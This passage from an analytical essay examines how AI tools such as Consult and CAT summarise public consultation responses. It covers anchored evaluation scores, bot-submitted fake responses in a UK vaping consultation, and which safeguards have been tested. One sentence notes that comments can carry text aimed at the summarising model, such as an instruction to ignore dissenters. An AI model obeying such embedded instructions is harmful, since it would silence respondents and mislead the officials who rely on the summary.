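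This comparison favours Consult, because the reviewers all started from the themes it had ticked. Suppose someone writes that closing the street would clean the air, protect children and shut out disabled drivers, and Consult ticks only cleaner air. One reviewer adds children's safety, and another adds disabled access. Consult scores 0.67 against each reviewer, but the reviewers score 0.5 against each other. Consult therefore looks more reliable than the reviewers, even though it missed two of the three arguments. The two published scores also come from different samples, and officials gave more feedback on the themes between the two stages.

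Responses from an organised campaign were harder. When two people reviewed each response, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against them, and they scored about 0.48 against each other. In a second stage with one reviewer per response, Consult's score rose to 0.86. The report calls these results encouraging but doesn't explain why the score nearly doubled. A jump that large may be due more to the reviewers, the sample or the list of themes than to the tool.

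The evaluation's comparison by disability is more convincing. Consult scored almost the same on responses from people who reported a disability or health condition (0.819) as on those from people who did not (0.815). Reviewers judged that no listed theme fitted 4.41% of the first group's responses and 4.39% of the second's. This is good evidence that the tool did not serve disabled respondents worse overall. It doesn't show that the tool kept rare arguments, because the comparison of rankings left out any theme with less than 5% of a question's responses.

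Press reports can make such comparisons look even better. The Independent Water Commission used Consult on a call for evidence about the water industry in England and Wales. Greenberg, writing for the news site Digit, relays that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. But matching either of two groups is easier than matching a particular one. If "agreed" means an exact match, Consult can have matched just one group in at most the 45% of cases where the groups differed, so it must have matched both in 38% to 55% of cases. Its average agreement with a single group was therefore between about 60% and 69%. This is still higher than 55%, but by much less than the 83% figure suggests.

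The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) has the best study design. CAT uses several language models and assigns a theme to a response only if most of them agree. In a test on 11 questions, people and the tool worked without access to each other's answers. The department also compared CAT's first output with the version that officials had corrected in live consultations.

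| Comparison | Did people see the tool's answer first? | F1 for assigning themes |
|---|---|---|
| Consult and reviewers, Scottish trial | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult and reviewers, benefits consultation | Yes | 0.82 |
| CAT and officials, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 |
| CAT and people, blind test | No | 0.75 |

The results for the lists of themes differed in the same way. CAT found about 75% of the themes that people had written independently, but its first list contained 90% of the themes that officials approved in the live consultations. Those consultations used different questions, which may have been easier. Still, part of the difference probably arises because officials who start from a draft accept choices they would not have made themselves. If so, a theme missing from the draft may also be missing from the final list.

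All these evaluations are from 2025, so they used older models than the leading ones of December 2026. A newer model might miss fewer themes, but it would still have an advantage if reviewers saw its answers first.

### What officials gain, and what they may not hear

The main argument for these tools is that more responses get read, and sooner. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the Incubator for AI's page on Consult, says that manual analysis can cost up to £100,000 per consultation and take months. Consult sorted the roughly 50,000 responses on water in about two hours for £240, according to Greenberg, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. The Department for Transport estimates that CAT saves 50–70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation.

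These tools also process every response, while manual analysis of a large consultation sometimes covers only a sample. The department's guidance on manual analysis suggests reading 100 to 200 responses to draw up the list of themes. If one response in 200 makes a particular argument, a random sample of 200 has a 37% chance of missing it. In a consultation with 50,000 responses, about 250 people would have made that argument. An analyst might notice it later, when assigning the remaining responses to themes, but a program that processes every response is more likely to find it at the start.

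Officials who rely on these summaries can miss arguments. Once they approve a list of themes, the language model sorts the responses into it, and an argument that isn't on the list may never reach the minister. Consult rarely used "Other", which suggests that this is a real danger. The danger is greater because most of the 50,000 responses on water probably went unchecked. In the other Consult trials, the median response took about 20 seconds to review, and at that pace 22 hours of checking would cover about 4,000 responses.

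Ministers have always relied on summaries, often by outside consultants, as supporters of these tools can point out. Manual sorting is also far from perfect, as the limited agreement between human reviewers shows. But different teams of people are likely to make different mistakes, while a tool that many departments share could make the same one in every consultation.

The Scottish reviewers liked having more time to think about what the responses meant for policy. This is useful if they spend some of that time reading original responses. In a press release about that trial, the UK government said that officials would always review the themes and how Consult sorts responses into them. The Department for Transport makes a formal review of the sorting optional and prefers to spend staff time on the themes.

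The department also advises officials to write "a dominant view was" instead of giving an exact percentage, because respondents are self-selected and people make mistakes when sorting responses.

### The vaping consultation

A count can also be wrong because many of the responses are fake. In October 2023, the UK government asked for views on restricting tobacco and vapes. *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that officials rejected 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, or 76%, as the work of automated programs. The rejected data did not match the route a person would take through the online form. Many responses were duplicates, sent in quick succession from a small number of internet addresses.

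Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath examined attempted bot interference in the UK consultation on disposable vapes in a study published in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) gives a detailed account of it. All but two of the rejected responses answered just three questions, and more than 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If officials had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, but 79.6% of the responses they accepted were in favour. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes this as the first peer-reviewed evidence of large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation.

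Nobody has established who sent the fake responses. The Guardian described them as AI-generated, but the study says only that they were automated. They contained no written answers, so producing them did not require a language model. They would not have changed a list of key points drawn from the text, but they could have distorted the figures for how common each argument was. If 5,000 people had made an argument in writing, that would be 18% of the genuine responses but only 4% of all responses.

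Fake written comments would do more damage. If someone added 100 machine-written objections about lost trade to the street thread, each under a different name, the thread would still contain the same four arguments, but lost trade would appear to come from 110 of 130 people, or 85%, instead of a third. Disabled access would fall from 13% of people to 3%, and a report that left out anything below 5% would omit it, even though the same four people still raised it. Fake comments can therefore affect coverage as well as prevalence, but a list that keeps rare arguments is harder to distort than a ranking.

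Removing similar comments only partly solves the problem, because real people also copy from campaigns. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reports that 26% of individual vape users' submissions to an Australian consultation contained text from an industry-led campaign's template. Some of those people may well have agreed with every word. It seems fairer to report campaign responses separately than to delete them or count them as if each person had thought of the argument independently. Language models make campaign responses harder to identify, since they can word the same template differently for each person.

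Officials used technical records to identify the fake British responses, which a summariser can't do if it receives only the text. Officials therefore have to screen responses before anybody groups or counts them. But in The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions, government told* (2024), Ireland's health department says it could not identify fraudulent responses to its own vaping consultation because it had collected no identifying information. It accepted people's word that they lived in Ireland.

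Comments can also contain text aimed at the summarising model itself, such as an instruction to ignore everyone who disagrees.

### Which safeguards have been tested?

The simplest safeguard is to link each point to the comments behind it. In Sensemaker's reports, readers can move the cursor over a citation to see the original statement and its votes. Such links can expose invented claims but not missing arguments, as with the street thread. Jigsaw does not say in its documentation how often the links support the sentence they follow, or how often readers use them. The Scottish trial offers a little evidence on how many examples people need. Reviewers first saw three responses for each theme, found these too few to judge the theme, and later got ten.

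Human correction has been tested the most. In the Scottish trial, it changed the most common theme on at least one question. But the trial also showed that officials can remove useful themes, and they found editing the list so demanding that Makinson and colleagues doubt the process could continue in that form. The tests also measure how much people changed, not how many errors they caught. To count those errors, a few people would have to label a sample of responses without seeing the tool's answers, then compare their labels with the corrected version. The blind test of CAT comes close, but it measured the tool without its human reviewers.

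Publishing how each comment was grouped would let outsiders check the work. Small and colleagues, for example, could reanalyse Polis's Bowling Green conversation five years later because its statements and votes were public. Consult's code is public, but it doesn't show how the tool sorted a particular set of responses.

In the vaping study, the health department first refused the researchers' request for records on grounds of cost, then withheld technical and demographic data under legal exemptions. The researchers eventually received the content of the rejected responses, but could not verify that the department had classified them correctly. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of the screening would help the next attacker and written answers may contain medical information. A department could still publish the themes it assigned to each response number, so respondents could look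 up their own without seeing anyone else's text.

The last safeguard is to let participants vote on the summary or correct it. Small and colleagues said they intended to show summaries to Polis participants for feedback, but the pilot did not test this. They also proposed having a language model rate how well a summary represents each comment, so that a human editor could start with the worst-represented ones. They suggested testing, too, whether someone who has read only the summary can predict how participants voted. If the disabled drivers' votes were the hardest to predict, the summary would probably need another sentence about their views.

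The closest published test of letting participants correct a summary used the Habermas Machine with small groups. In a public consultation, the respondents who came back to read a draft might be the most committed. A vote on the summary would also need protection from fraud, since anyone who can submit 90,000 false responses to a consultation could submit as many false votes.
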